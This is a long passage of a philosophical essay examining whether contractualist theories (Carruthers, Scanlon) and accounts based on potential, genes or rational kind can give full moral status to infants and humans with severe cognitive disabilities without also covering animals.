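The comparison with mountains is weak because nothing feels good or bad to a mountain. The charge of circularity is more serious, but it applies equally to trustees for newborns and for Clara. Stark can accept this circularity because Rawls builds convictions about fairness into his original position and does not claim to derive morality without moral assumptions. Carruthers can't accept it, so he needs to show that self-interested parties would protect human beings who cannot reason. He accepts that if they would not, contractualism is "doomed as an acceptable moral theory".

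### Two arguments for protecting every human being

Carruthers first rejects two proposals. One is Rawls's idea that the parties choose on behalf of family lines, which would protect all their descendants. Carruthers thinks this works behind the veil, but that in Scanlon's version of contractualism, people who know they will never have children could reject it. The other is that each party would want protection in case she became senile. He replies that many people say they would rather die than become senile, and he doubts that the senile person would still be the same person.

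The first argument he accepts is the boundary argument. No clear line separates a baby from an adult, or an adult of low intelligence from one with a severe cognitive disability. The parties could agree in theory that rights belong only to rational agents, or that rights increase with rationality. But they know that most people are not careful theorists. Once people were used to denying rights to some human beings, they might deny them to others whom they thought deviant or stupid. The line between humans and animals, however, is sharp, and Carruthers thinks nobody would take seriously an argument that used the treatment of dogs to justify treating a hated minority the same way. So the parties should give rights to all human beings and to no animals.

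The stability argument is that people generally care about their children and aged parents as much as they care about anything, so they could not live with rules that left these relatives without standing. Carruthers considers whether it would be enough to protect infants out of respect for their parents' feelings, and compares this with protecting a car. Suppose your Mercedes blocks the way out of a mine shaft, and I will be stuck there for five days unless I destroy it. You would have to accept that I may destroy the car, but no parent could accept the destruction of a child in the same position. In the later essay he imagines a state that kills senile people for their organs and compensates their families. The parties can foresee that the families would fight.

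In his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, Carruthers relies on natural sympathy instead of the boundary argument. He argues that humans naturally feel for others who share the human form, and that someone who learned to ignore this feeling toward babies and old people might be able to ignore it toward anyone, whereas a butcher can kill animals and still be a good father.

### Whose sake is it for?

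Some historical evidence supports Carruthers's fear. The Nazi program of killing disabled people, which began in 1939, later supplied staff and methods to the extermination camps. But the danger to other people would be a strange explanation of why killing those patients was wrong.

*The Argument from Marginal Cases and the Slippery Slope Objection* (Tanner, 2009) argues that such reasoning fails to give these humans the direct moral status its defenders intend. Boonin-Vail considers a similar objection, that the parties would agree only to treat newborns *as if* they had standing, for everyone else's benefit. Carruthers had replied that a contractualist cannot distinguish between having standing and being treated as if one had it. On his view, if rational agents would agree to a rule giving newborns rights, then newborns have rights, and there is no further fact about whether they really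 deserve them.

Boonin-Vail accepts this reply for the sake of argument and uses it against Carruthers. Carruthers also thinks the parties would encourage sympathy, because kind people are safer to live with, and that a sympathetic person helps a suffering animal for its own sake. The parties would therefore want people to treat animals as mattering in themselves. If that is enough to give newborns standing, it should be enough for animals. Carruthers says animals' standing is an illusion that disappears when people reflect on why sympathy is useful. But newborns' standing would disappear in the same way, because the parties' reasons for granting it are also about rational agents.

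Robinson defends Carruthers by noting that he writes about humans mostly in terms of rights and about animals in terms of cruelty and sympathy. The parties might agree to a list of rights for newborns but only to a ban on cruelty to animals. In *Reply*, Boonin-Vail accepts that humans who cannot reason might therefore have more rights than animals, but he denies that direct standing comes in degrees. A being with few rights has those rights as fully as anyone.

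This seems the right result, because both groups are protected in the same indirect way, though perhaps not to the same degree. In the later essay, Carruthers insists that infants are not second-class citizens, since they have the same basic rights as adults. The rights may well be the same, but adults have them because they would demand them for themselves, while infants have them because adults would be worse off without the rule.

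### Infants nobody fights for

Carruthers anticipates the objection that many stable societies have allowed infanticide and still treated the surviving children tenderly. He first replies that tradition and religion sustained these practices, whereas modern societies have to defend their rules in open discussion. He also notes that most of these societies lived close to starvation. He compares their situation to that of two divers trapped with six hours of air and at least twelve hours to wait for rescue. The weaker diver could not survive without the other's help, and he thinks the stronger one may kill her to save herself without denying that the weaker diver has rights. He adds that parents usually abandoned infants rather than killing them, and that a person can refuse a rescue that demands great sacrifice without denying the victim's moral standing.

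These replies explain some of the cases, but families in ancient Greece and Rome also abandoned newborns, and not all of them were near starvation. Carruthers says it is enough that denying infants standing "would be disastrous for us". This suggests that a society that could deny them standing calmly, without relying on myths, would be making no mistake.

A modern society might be able to permit infanticide. A rich country could, for example, let parents, and nobody else, have a newborn killed painlessly in its first week. Parents who wanted to keep their child would never lose it under this law, so their love would give them no reason to resist. Other people might resist because they think the law wrongs the child, but Carruthers does not let the parties take account of moral beliefs. The stability argument therefore protects newborns from everyone except their own parents. The boundary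 argument adds little here, because a date of birth is as easy to check as a species. Carruthers would have to show that the habit of killing newborns in their first week would spread, and the societies that were tender to the surviving children are some evidence that it need not.

Norcross doubts both of Carruthers's claims about human psychology. Most countries already treat some people with severe cognitive disabilities differently, for example by not letting them vote, without taking the vote from other citizens. That is weak evidence, since someone who can't understand an election loses little by not voting. In his stronger objection, Norcross imagines a birth defect that causes severe cognitive disability, turns the skin green, and prevents any bond between parent and child. The parties could deny these children standing without much risk, since everyone could identify them and nobody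 would fight for them. Yet the children would differ from other disabled children only in their skin color and the missing bond with their parents.

Carruthers might say that philosophers would expose the distinction as arbitrary, so a rule based on it would not last. Norcross replies that philosophers have offered equally good arguments against the distinction between these humans and many animals, so a rule based on that distinction should be unstable too. The difficulty also arises without an invented disease, because nobody would take up arms for the man in the institution either. Only the boundary argument could protect him, and it may fail because his lifelong disability may be so severe that nobody would mistake him for a rational agent.

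### If people loved animals as much

The stability argument also seems to give standing to any animal that people love enough. Carruthers answers that attachment to pets is probably a product of some cultures, whereas attachment to infants and aged relatives is part of human nature. He adds that attachment to pets is rarely as deep, since most people accept that a dog must be given up if a child has a dangerous allergy to it. He says activists who break the law to free laboratory animals are acting on moral beliefs, which the parties are not allowed to consider.

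Carruthers is probably right about most pet owners. But his answer implies that if people everywhere came to love their dogs as they love their children, the parties would have to give dogs rights, although nothing about dogs had changed. He also says that the parties might arrange society so that people do not form attachments that interfere with correct moral decisions. It would be odd to say this about attachments to disabled children, yet his only reason for treating those attachments differently is that they are harder to prevent.

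Boonin-Vail thinks that even people's present feelings would lead the parties to protect animals more than Carruthers wants. Behind the veil, Ana does not know whether she will be indifferent to pigs or deeply distressed by what happens to them. Carruthers grants that factory farming serves trivial ends, such as cheaper meat, but says that people whom it upsets can avoid thinking about it, as they can with other people's private sex lives. Boonin-Vail replies that some people cannot help thinking about both, so the parties would have to compare what each side would lose. A ban on gay sex would harm gay people far more than it would help those who disapprove, but a diner loses very little by eating tomato sauce instead of meat sauce. This is a good objection to Carruthers's position on farming, though it would still protect pigs only because people care about them.

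Carruthers himself illustrates that last difficulty with Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth forever with only a cat for company and uses the cat as a dartboard. No animal lover will ever know, yet her act seems wrong. In the later essay, he answers that it shows a cruel character, and that cruelty is a vice because cruel people tend to harm other people. He accepts that this depends on local culture. Where people do not keep pets, someone who slowly strangles a dog because he believes it improves the meat may show no cruelty. Kant's duties about animals had a similar weakness. Norcross argues that if people learned that Mother Teresa had tortured cats for fun, they would not conclude that she must have been a danger to people or that the torture was harmless after all.

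### Hiding species, or reason itself

Regan had proposed a more direct way to include animals. If the veil hides a person's race and sex, it could hide her species too. The parties would then protect animals for the same reason they protect the poor.

*Contractualism and Animals* concedes that the parties could set aside even the fact that they are rational. They would only have to reason without some of what they know, not imagine that they are disembodied souls waiting for a body. But Carruthers thinks excluding this knowledge would leave contractualism unable to explain where morality comes from or why people care about it. On his account, people construct moral rules so that they can live together, and evolution gave them a desire to justify themselves to each other.

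Even if this is true, it explains only how people came to have moral concepts, and the origin of a concept need not limit what it applies to. People may have learned to count to keep track of food and trade, but they can also count stars. Carruthers anticipates something like this objection, and replies that if the contract expresses what morality is for us, there is no moral standpoint from which anyone could criticize it. That would be a good reply to someone who already accepted his theory, but the question is whether the theory's treatment of infants and animals is a reason to reject it.

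In the later essay, Carruthers gives another reason for letting the parties know their species. The veil is meant to hide what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, and many people think that species matters. He admits that a theorist who designs the veil this way relies on his own moral beliefs. The parties' decision to leave out animals is then no evidence that animals don't matter, because the theorist has already assumed that species may matter. Norcross says that all the well-known versions of social contract theory beg the question against animals, and he seems to be right on this point.

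Swanson (2011), in *Contractualism and the Moral Status of Animals*, goes further and argues that contractualism gives animals full moral standing, because they have the three characteristics that qualify a being as a contracting agent. But if animals can pass the test for being a party, it is hard to see how the parties could compare principles and agree on some, as Carruthers and Rawls require.

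The result also depends on what the veil hides. If Ana does not know her species but does know that she can reason, she will protect Martians and perhaps an unusually clever ape, but she has no reason of her own to protect a pig or a newborn. To include them, the veil must also hide whether she can reason. She may then turn out to be Clara, the man in the institution, or a hen in a cage, so she has a strong reason to rule out anything that would make those lives terrible.

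This version gives Clara the same place in the agreement as Ana, whether or not anyone loves her. But it requires the parties to know much more about what is good for each kind of being. Rawls has them compare shares of liberties, opportunities and income, which are no use to a hen. They would also have to judge how much a hen loses by a painless death. If they thought she loses very little, they might allow farmers to kill hens painlessly, and would then have to decide whether to allow the same for a human being with the same capacities.

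## Scanlon: what could be justified to someone who cannot reason

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose version of contractualism Carruthers also used, asks in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) which principles people can justify to one another. On his theory, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon assumes that the people judging the principles are well informed rather than behind a veil of ignorance, that nobody is forcing them, and that each wants principles the others could accept too.

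Suppose Ben promises to drive Ana to the hospital and then stays at home to watch football. If a principle allowed people to break promises whenever something more enjoyable came up, Ana could not rely on anyone's promises. Ben could have avoided the burden of a stricter principle by not promising, so his objection to it is weak. Ana can therefore reasonably reject the principle that lets him stay at home, and he wrongs her by doing so. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, allows exceptions. If Ben stops on the way to pull a child out of a canal, the child could reasonably reject a principle that told him to drive on.

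Scanlon now somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality depends on an agreement. He thinks morality depends on the reasons people have for and against a principle, so Ana's objection counts even if she is too shy to make it. Her reasons have to be personal, meaning they must come from how living under the principle would affect her own life.

Scanlon's test also requires Ana to weigh her own reasons against everyone else's. Gauthier doesn't require this, and neither does the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who asks only whether each person has reason, given her own values, to prefer a rule to having no rule. On Gaus's test, one person who thinks the poor undeserving is enough to defeat a duty to help them. Scanlon asks what respect this shows to the people who need the help. On his own test, Ana can't dismiss Clara's needs on the grounds that Clara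 has nothing to offer her, provided that Ana owes Clara a justification.

### Who can ask for a justification

Scanlon thinks people have reason to care about these principles because it is appealing to live with others on terms one can justify to them. If Ana complains, Ben can tell her that the principle he followed takes her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Clara can't make such a complaint or understand the answer, and neither can a newborn or a dog.

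Scanlon therefore starts from beings with "judgment-sensitive attitudes", meaning attitudes we can sensibly ask someone to give reasons for. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore 2021) lists beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears as examples. A man who fears flying can consider whether the accident figures justify his fear, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify being thirsty. Elmore, following Alasdair MacIntyre, adds that animals act for reasons too. But he thinks judgment-sensitive attitudes also require the ability to ask whether a reason is good, which Korsgaard likewise denies to other animals.

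In the book, Scanlon considers five places to draw the boundary, each narrower than the last:

1. beings that have a good, so that things can go better or worse for them, which might include trees;
2. those that are also conscious and can feel pain;
3. those that can also hold judgment-sensitive attitudes;
4. those that can also reason about right and wrong;
5. those with whom it is also to our advantage to cooperate.

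Gauthier limits moral status to beings with whom we benefit from agreeing to mutual restraint. Scanlon thinks that the ability to feel pain is not enough to make a being someone we can wrong, so he starts with beings that can hold judgment-sensitive attitudes, which are attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions. He then extends this group to infants and young children, because they will normally develop these attitudes and so are not a separate kind of creature from adults. A child who is hurt today may ask for a justification years later.

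Scanlon includes Clara because of what he calls the tie of birth. He says that being "of human born" gives other people strong reason to treat her as having the same status as any other human being. Since she can't judge principles, people have to ask what she could reasonably reject if she understood the question, and a trustee can do this for her. In Scanlon's view, Clara has reason to want whatever any human being has reason to want, as long as she is capable of benefiting from it. The trustee can therefore claim food, company and freedom from pain for her, but not a place at a university.

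### Taking Clara's bone marrow

Suppose Clara's bone marrow has a rare property, and doctors want to take some every month for a year. Staff would have to hold her down. Each procedure would leave her in pain for several days, and she would not know why it was happening or when it would stop. Doctors could use the marrow to cure ten thousand people of a mild rash one day sooner.

Clara's trustee has to consider a principle that would permit this. Scanlon lets a person add up the burdens a principle would impose on her, so the trustee can count all twelve bouts of pain together. He doesn't let the patients add their benefits together, because each must object for herself. The strongest objection any of them has to sparing Clara is one more day of itching. Her trustee can therefore reasonably reject the principle, and doctors who took the marrow would wrong her. A utilitarian would have to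 add up ten thousand itchy days and might reach a different answer.

The case is harder if only Clara's marrow could save one man's life, because he would lose far more without it than she would lose by giving it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Scanlon would have to side with the man. In Parfit's example, giving White an organ would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Scanlon had written that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you when every alternative would burden others much more. This seems to mean that Grey must give up the organ, which most people would deny.

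Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only this one operation and ignores what it would be like to live under the principle. If doctors could take an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, nobody could count on keeping any organ. White could keep his new one only until someone else needed it more. Since everyone is both a possible donor and a possible recipient, Scanlon thinks people have more reason to want secure possession of their own bodies.

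This reply doesn't protect Clara as well as it protects Grey. Scanlon describes security as consisting partly of justified confidence that other people accept the rules. Clara can't have that confidence, and her trustee may claim only what she can benefit from. A narrower principle could allow doctors to take marrow without consent only from people who can't worry about it beforehand. Everyone else would keep their security, except that they might fear an injury that would put them in Clara's position.

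The trustee can still object that pain is as bad for Clara as for anyone. He can also object that a woman whom staff hold down every month will learn to dread the sound of the door, so she has an interest in security even if she has no beliefs about rules. He can't just say that she has a right to her own body, because Scanlon wants his theory to explain why people have such rights.

The trustee might also complain that the principle is unfair, since Scanlon allows people to object to principles that arbitrarily favor others. But Clara would never know that other people were exempt, so it is hard to say that fairness benefits her. If the trustee imagines a Clara who understands the question, she would certainly resent being singled out, but she would also want a vote and a career, which Scanlon doesn't let the trustee claim for her. Until Scanlon says how much of this imagined understanding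 the trustee may use, Clara's protection against a man who needs her marrow to live depends mostly on how badly the procedure would hurt and frighten her.

### Wrong without wronging anyone

On Scanlon's theory, nobody owes animals a justification, but how people treat them can still be wrong in a wider sense, meaning that there is a serious moral objection to it. He thinks that pain is bad, whoever feels it, and that people have reason to prevent it. Carruthers could say only that Astrid's cruelty to her cat on the spaceship shows a bad character. Scanlon can say that the cat's pain is itself a reason for her to stop, though he still denies that she wrongs the cat. His explanation is much closer to what most people think is wrong with her cruelty.

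In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) explains that he at first meant his theory to cover all of morality. He later noticed moral faults that it missed, such as failing to care about one's children or to develop one's talents, and he now claims to explain only what people owe to each other. Parfit suggested that this made the theory trivial, because it now covered only the part of morality that fitted it. Scanlon answers with what he calls the remorse test, which takes two faults to belong to different subjects if the reasons for caring about them differ. A man who has wasted his talent may regret it, but if he has cheated his brother, his remorse is about his brother, who has an objection that he can't answer.

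Elmore applies the same test to his dog. When he is in a bad mood and yells at her over something trivial, he feels that he has wronged her and tries to make it up to her with petting or a treat. Scanlon admits that it can seem we should feel guilty toward an animal for torturing it. Elmore thinks that people who feel no such guilt have absorbed a cultural bias in favor of humans. This argument is weak, because they could reply that dog owners treat their pets too much like people. But Scanlon can't easily dismiss Elmore's feeling, because he relies on such feelings to show that what we owe to each other is a distinct subject.

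The distinction matters when people choose principles. Scanlon holds that animals give people only impersonal reasons, and nobody can reject a principle for an impersonal reason alone. A woman who wants to live in a way that respects animals can reject a principle that would stop her from helping them, but she can't reject one just because it lets other people ignore them. Elmore objects that this puts pigs in the same category as the Grand Canyon. Two reasons of the same type can differ enormously in strength, though, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A bigger problem is that nobody can object on the pigs' behalf to a principle that permits factory farming, however much the pigs suffer. Scanlon can still call the farming seriously wrong in the wider sense, but it isn't clear how he would weigh that wrong against what people owe to each other.

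### A trustee for a chimpanzee

Scanlon allows that appointing trustees for animals would be a consistent extension of his theory, but he decides against it. Elmore finds two reasons for this in Scanlon's book. One is that a trustee for an animal would object only to pain, and causing pain is already wrong in the wider sense, so appointing one would make little practical difference. The other is that human beings have a significantly different status, even when they are infants or have severe disabilities.

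It is hard to see why the trustee should object only to pain. If a doctor proposed to kill Clara painlessly, her trustee would surely object that she enjoys music and company and would lose years of both. A chimpanzee's trustee could say much the same about climbing and grooming. Allowing these objections would make a large practical difference, because a trustee who could object only to pain would have no objection to a painless killing.

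The fact that animals never reject anything is not an objection either. The philosopher Matthew Talbert, whom Elmore follows here, observes that ordinary adults often don't reject anything. Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject if they were thoughtful enough, which may be very different from what they would say. Talbert concludes that Scanlon's theory already treats each adult as if she were her own trustee. If so, the theory concerns what is good or bad for someone from her own point of view, and animals have a point of view too. But an adult can at least be given the justification and consider it, and Scanlon could say that this is why he starts with adults.

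Scanlon can't say this about Clara. If a human being and a chimpanzee have the same capacities, as in the hepatitis trial, both can benefit from the same things, so their trustees would have almost the same objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disability points out that if animals could have trustees of this kind, and having one were enough for full moral status, a vast number of primates and other mammals would qualify. To avoid this, Scanlon has to explain why the human being gets a trustee and the chimpanzee doesn't, and his only explanation is the tie of birth.

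### Whose judgment the trustee expresses

A trustee hardly needs to know Clara to object to pain on her behalf, but other choices are harder. Suppose she could stay in the house where she grew up or move to a livelier one. If her trustee likes quiet, he may mistake his own preference for hers. McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, quote Kristina Chew, the mother of an autistic boy who speaks very little. Chew writes that she may be very wrong about what her son experiences, and worries that people will replace the voices of autistic people with their own.

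In 2009, the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that a trustee could work as a mental prosthesis. A person with an artificial leg still decides where to walk. In the same way, they argued, a trustee could do part or all of someone's thinking without replacing her ideas with his. He draws out what she likes and dislikes, builds from this a conception of a good life for her, and looks for alternatives when part of it proves unrealistic. If Clara grows calm near water, he might take her to a lake for an afternoon and then for a week, and watch whether she settles.

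Silvers and Francis want the trustee to keep his own personality out of the result. They also think his help should imitate the missing ability. They compare this to sprinting, where officials allow athletes to run on artificial feet but not on wheels, because rolling doesn't count as running.

If this worked, Clara could, with her trustee's help, have something like a conception of the good, which is one of the two powers that Rawls requires. Silvers and Francis don't claim that she could therefore meet a test of reason, or that anyone's moral status depends on having such a trustee.

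David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan replied in 2012 that it is unclear how thinking could belong to Clara if her trustee did all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a problem of authorship. An artificial leg needs someone to walk with it, and an interpreter needs someone who has already said something. If Clara likes water and her trustee works out how she can live near it, the plan is his, even though it is based on her preference. If that makes the result a joint product, the same is true when an owner makes plans around what a dog likes.

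*The Disabled Contract*, a book about social contract theory and severe intellectual disability, reaches a similar conclusion. According to the book, mental prostheses are promising for people with less serious disabilities, but implausible for many people with profound ones unless the idea is changed beyond recognition.

McCarthy and Howard also reject the prosthesis, though they want patients with intellectual disabilities to have help making decisions. They point out that people often trust a friend's advice because of who she is, so it would be a mistake to ask the friend to put her personality aside. They compare a good trustee to an octopus's arm, which explores partly on its own while the animal stays in charge. Limits on the trustee's power protect the patient. He must publicly justify his decision in terms of the patient's own outlook, and she must be able to contest both the decision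 and his role. If her behavior looks like an objection, nobody may count her as endorsing the decision.

Clara seems to object when she struggles against the staff who hold her down. But a small child also struggles against a vaccination, and most people think the child's parents may go ahead with it. McCarthy and Howard would look for a stable outlook behind the reaction, and they say their account applies mainly to patients who give clear signs of having one.

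Some patients do give clear signs, which the people deciding for them ignore. McCarthy and Howard discuss *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007), in which a federal appeals court considered surgery on people with intellectual disabilities who had expressed clear wishes about it. The court held that because these patients had never had the legal capacity to decide, decisions should follow a good-faith view of their best interests rather than their known wishes. A trustee who assumes that someone has no judgment of her own can therefore wrong her as badly as one who invents a judgment for her.

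Scanlon can avoid the dispute over authorship because he needs to know which principles Clara has reason to reject, and the trustee's judgment about this doesn't have to be hers. Her reasons depend on what is good or bad for her, which another person can judge, though he may get it wrong. But if someone else can do all the reasoning, Clara's place in morality does not depend on her ability to reason, and trusteeship cannot explain why she has that place.

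### What birth adds

So the tie of birth alone has to explain why Clara is inside the boundary and a chimpanzee with the same capacities is outside. This tie has some advantages over the earlier proposals. The man whom nobody visits in the institution has the same tie as everyone else, so his status no longer depends on whether people are fond of him. The seven-year-old whom a geneticist assigned to another species would still have the tie, because her parents are human. An infant with anencephaly has it as well, but if he is never conscious, he can't benefit from anything, so his trustee would have nothing to claim for him.

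Scanlon denies that it is prejudice to give weight to the fact that someone was born human. He says that our relation to human beings who cannot reason gives us a reason to accept that we must be able to justify our actions to them. Elmore, agreeing with Talbert, thinks this denial fails if being born human is enough to be owed justification, whatever one's present or future capacities. Elmore imagines a man whose cognitively disabled son gestures that he would like a sandwich. The man has a relationship with the boy, and the boy is capable of such relationships. These seem much better reasons not to hit or ignore the boy than the fact that he belongs to a species whose members normally reason, and they are also reasons not to kick a dog.

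The example is a little unfair, because a son has claims on his father that other people don't have. Scanlon needs a tie that also holds between strangers, and he may be right that there is one. But whether or not human fellowship can ground moral status in its own right, his argument has a gap. He began with beings who can weigh reasons because such beings can ask for a justification and understand it. The tie of birth doesn't enable Clara to do either. It gives other people a reason, based on their relation to her, to treat her as if she could.

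If a friend offered to steal a stranger's kidney for you, Scanlon says, you should not be reassured, because the offer would show that your friend spares *your* kidneys only because he happens to like you. Elmore uses the story against people who love dogs and eat pigs. One could also use it against the tie of birth. Nobody can lose that tie, so it is steadier than affection, but it too protects Clara because of her connection to us.

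McMahan illustrates this with Martians who are intelligent and morally sensitive. If the reason to give Clara the same status as other human beings is that they share a tie of birth with her, it doesn't apply to the Martians. They might spare her out of respect for human beings who care about her, but they wouldn't owe her a justification, as they would Ana. This falls short of full moral status, which is supposed to bind every moral agent.

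Scanlon also describes the boundary in a way that would bind the Martians. He says the beings to whom we owe justification include at least those "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes". Clara belongs to such a kind, and a Martian could recognize this as easily as Ana can. But then her status comes from what human beings can normally do, not from a tie to anyone. Scanlon would have to explain why their abilities should determine how anyone treats a woman who doesn't share them.

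## Counting those who could have reasoned

Clara cannot reason, but on Scanlon's wider description of the boundary she is still connected to reason, because she belongs to a kind that normally can. Other philosophers have looked for a similar connection that is easier to defend. They keep reason as the ground of full moral status, but say that a being need not be able to use it. It may be enough that the being will reason later, has the genes for reasoning, belongs to a kind that reasons, has a body and mind organized for reasoning, or could have reasoned if something had gone differently. Most of these philosophers mean to describe facts about the individual, which a moral individualist could accept. If one of the proposals worked, it could protect newborns and Clara without giving the same protection to chimpanzees.

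It helps to test them on an animal with the same connection to reason. McMahan imagined one in his 1996 paper *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*. Geneticists give a chimpanzee the intellectual and emotional capacities of an ordinary ten-year-old child. It uses them for some years, until brain damage reduces it to the level of a normal chimpanzee. It then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees, and nothing in its mental life distinguishes it from them. In another version, the animal has no brain damage, but someone keeps it permanently drugged.

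McMahan used the example in an argument about misfortune. On one common view, an individual is badly off if its life falls far short of what the normal capacities of its species make possible. The altered chimpanzee now lives as well as chimpanzees normally can, so on this view the injury has not left it badly off. McMahan thought this conclusion was clearly wrong.

The same animal is a test case for theories of moral status. It now has the same capacities as an ordinary chimpanzee, but it used to think about as well as a child whom nearly everyone regards as having full moral status. Anyone who ranks a disabled human being above an ordinary chimpanzee because of the human's connection with reason has to say whether the altered chimpanzee has that connection too.

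### Potential

On the potential account, a being has full moral status if it can reason or can develop the ability to reason while remaining the same individual. Newborns and one-year-olds qualify. Ordinary chimpanzees do not, and neither does Clara, whose disability is permanent, or an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, who will die before he can reason.

Embryos qualify too, unless the theory adds a further condition. Boonin-Vail requires both a future like ours and conscious desires that can be satisfied only if the being has a future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most two-year-olds meet both conditions, since a child who wants avocado tomorrow has to be alive tomorrow to get it. An embryo fails the second condition because it has no desires. It is less clear whether a newborn meets it, since a newborn may want only to be fed now.

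The meaning of "can develop" also matters. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman once denied that a fetus has the relevant potential if it will in fact die before birth, whatever the cause. If we applied the same reading to newborns, any infant whom somebody was about to kill would lack moral status just when he most needed it.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, raised the best-known objection to the potential account. He argued that a potential rational agent does not yet have the rights of a rational agent, just as a potential president of the United States has no right to command the armed forces. Some philosophers have disputed this comparison, but similar ones are easy to find. A small child will probably be an adult one day, but she does not yet have an adult's right to watch whatever she likes on television.

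People do treat those with potential differently, though. They give scholarships to children who might become fine musicians. Adults who never taught a seven-year-old to read would wrong her, partly because she will one day be able to vote, but not teaching a dog to read doesn't wrong the dog. The encyclopedia suggests that this difference might extend to killing, which would destroy the potential altogether.

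These examples show that a child's future can give her claims now. But it may do so only because she already matters. In that case, her potential affects what people owe her, not whether they owe her anything. A crown prince's future as king doesn't let him command the army now. It leads people to guard him more closely than other boys, but they do so for the sake of the kingdom.

The philosopher Peter McInerney raised a different objection. He argued that losing a future is a moral problem only if the being has close enough psychological connections with the person who would live it, and that a fetus lacks them. A newborn has more of these connections than a fetus, but still very few. Adults remember nothing of their first weeks, though those weeks may have shaped them.

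Whether someone has the potential to reason also depends on how much outside help counts. McMahan points out that an ordinary infant, if abandoned, might grow up feral and never reason well, so even he needs a good deal of help from other people to realize his potential. If surgeons routinely transplanted eyes, we would say that a woman born blind because of faulty eyes had the potential to see. When a drug supplies a chemical that a patient's brain is short of, people say that it brings out abilities she already had. Growing new brain tissue does not seem so different.

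But if any change counts as long as the individual survives it, Clara and every chimpanzee will acquire the potential to reason on the day surgeons learn to enlarge brains. McMahan wanted to limit potential to what is already present in an individual's physical make-up, but admitted he could not say where the limit lies.

The drugged chimpanzee has potential in any ordinary sense, because it will reason again if someone stops the drug. The potential account gives it the same status as a child, which seems right. The brain-damaged chimpanzee has lost its potential, so it has the same status as the animal grooming it. A man who has had a profound cognitive disability since he went without oxygen during birth has also lost his potential, so the account excludes him too.

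A defender could count capacities or potential that someone used to have. McMahan himself wrote in 1996 that people who lose their capacities do not become lower beings. His example was the philosopher Bertrand Russell after an imaginary stroke that left him with the well-being of a contented dog. Russell would have suffered a catastrophe, but his rank would still depend on the highest capacities he had reached, or perhaps on the highest he had had the potential to reach. On that view, the altered chimpanzee and the man with the birth injury both keep their status. According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear how anyone could defend this view. The view would also still leave out people who never had the potential to reason.

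McMahan describes two infants, neither of whom will develop further. One had an ordinary brain until an injury, and the other's brain was limited from the start. He thought that if doctors could treat only one, it would be more important to repair the injured brain than to enlarge the other. An account based on past potential implies that it would also be worse to *kill* the first infant than the second, which is much harder to believe, even if he is right about treatment.

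### The genes for moral agency

In 2010 the philosopher S. Matthew Liao proposed that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the physical code that produces a moral agent when development goes normally. An organism can have this code even if something has made that development impossible. The man with the birth injury still has it in nearly every cell of his body, so he has rights on Liao's account.

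The account includes newborns and everyone whose disability comes from an injury, an infection or a lack of oxygen. It doesn't mention species, and a Martian with a suitable code would qualify, so Liao could say that it protects human beings without favoring them for being human. But like Kain's reading of Kant, it includes embryos, because they already have the code.

Whether it includes Clara depends on what caused her disability. In Tay-Sachs disease, the faulty gene codes for an enzyme that clears fatty material out of nerve cells. Such an infant plausibly has the instructions for a reasoning brain, and something else destroys the brain. Other disorders affect the genes that build the brain. If the basis for moral agency includes every gene that a reasoning brain needs, people with those disorders lack it. If it includes only some of them, Liao has to say which, and he can't choose the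 ones that human beings share with chimpanzees. McMahan remarks that, apart from our close relatives, we are only marginally closer genetically to people with severe cognitive disabilities than to chimpanzees.

The philosopher Christopher Grau replied that Liao's account gives rights to some beings who may not deserve them and offers no grounds for giving them to others who arguably do. He encouraged Liao to move closer to a traditional speciesist view. This would solve the problem of genetic disorders, since a person whose genes cannot produce a moral agent is still human, but Liao's account would lose the advantage of not mentioning species.

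The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection to views of this sort: genes don't seem to matter morally in themselves. People value reason because of what a reasoning being can do and understand, and a DNA sequence that will never lead to any of this doesn't obviously share that value. Liao can reply that the genetic code makes reason possible, but reason also requires oxygen and a working liver.

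On this account, the altered chimpanzee still has rights after brain damage if its engineered genes were enough for moral agency, because the damage leaves those genes unchanged. An ordinary chimpanzee has no such claim. Suppose other scientists had given another chimpanzee the same abilities by surgery, and it later suffered the same damage. The two animals had learned the same things, had the same friends and lost the same abilities. On the genetic account, only the first keeps a claim based on reason, because the second never had the genes. It would be strange if so much depended on which technique the scientists used.

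### A rational kind

In defending medical experiments on animals in 1986, the American philosopher Carl Cohen wrote that a disability doesn't remove anyone from the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind." On this account, a being has full moral status if it belongs to a kind whose normal members can reason. Such a being has a rational nature even if something prevents it from ever reasoning. In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba quote Cohen's later statement that the capacity for moral judgment is not a test to give human beings one by one.

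Several opponents of abortion hold similar views. John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, says that to be a person is to belong to a kind with a rational nature. Patrick Lee and Robert George distinguish abilities someone can use now from a basic capacity she has because of what she is. They argue that only the basic capacity can explain why people are equals, since people differ greatly in how well they reason but are all equally human.

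The account includes every living human organism, from the embryo to the infant with anencephaly. It also places obligations on the Martians, which the tie of birth did not.

McMahan objects to the step from the kind to the individual. Clara belongs to the human species however biologists define it, so the ability to reason is common among its members but not a condition of membership. McMahan sees no reason why a common feature should become part of Clara's own nature just because she is a member. He adds that defenders of the argument must already agree that the conditions of membership don't confer status by themselves, since otherwise they wouldn't need to mention what normal human beings can do.

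McMahan thinks the argument appeals to people because they usually see it raise someone's status, so he tries a case where it lowers it. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true, and every human being is born sinful and deserves Hell unless Jesus saves her. God mysteriously creates one woman without original sin, in a society where nobody has heard of Jesus. Should God send her to Hell because she belongs to a kind that is normally sinful? McMahan expects most people to say that a just God would consider whether she herself is sinful.

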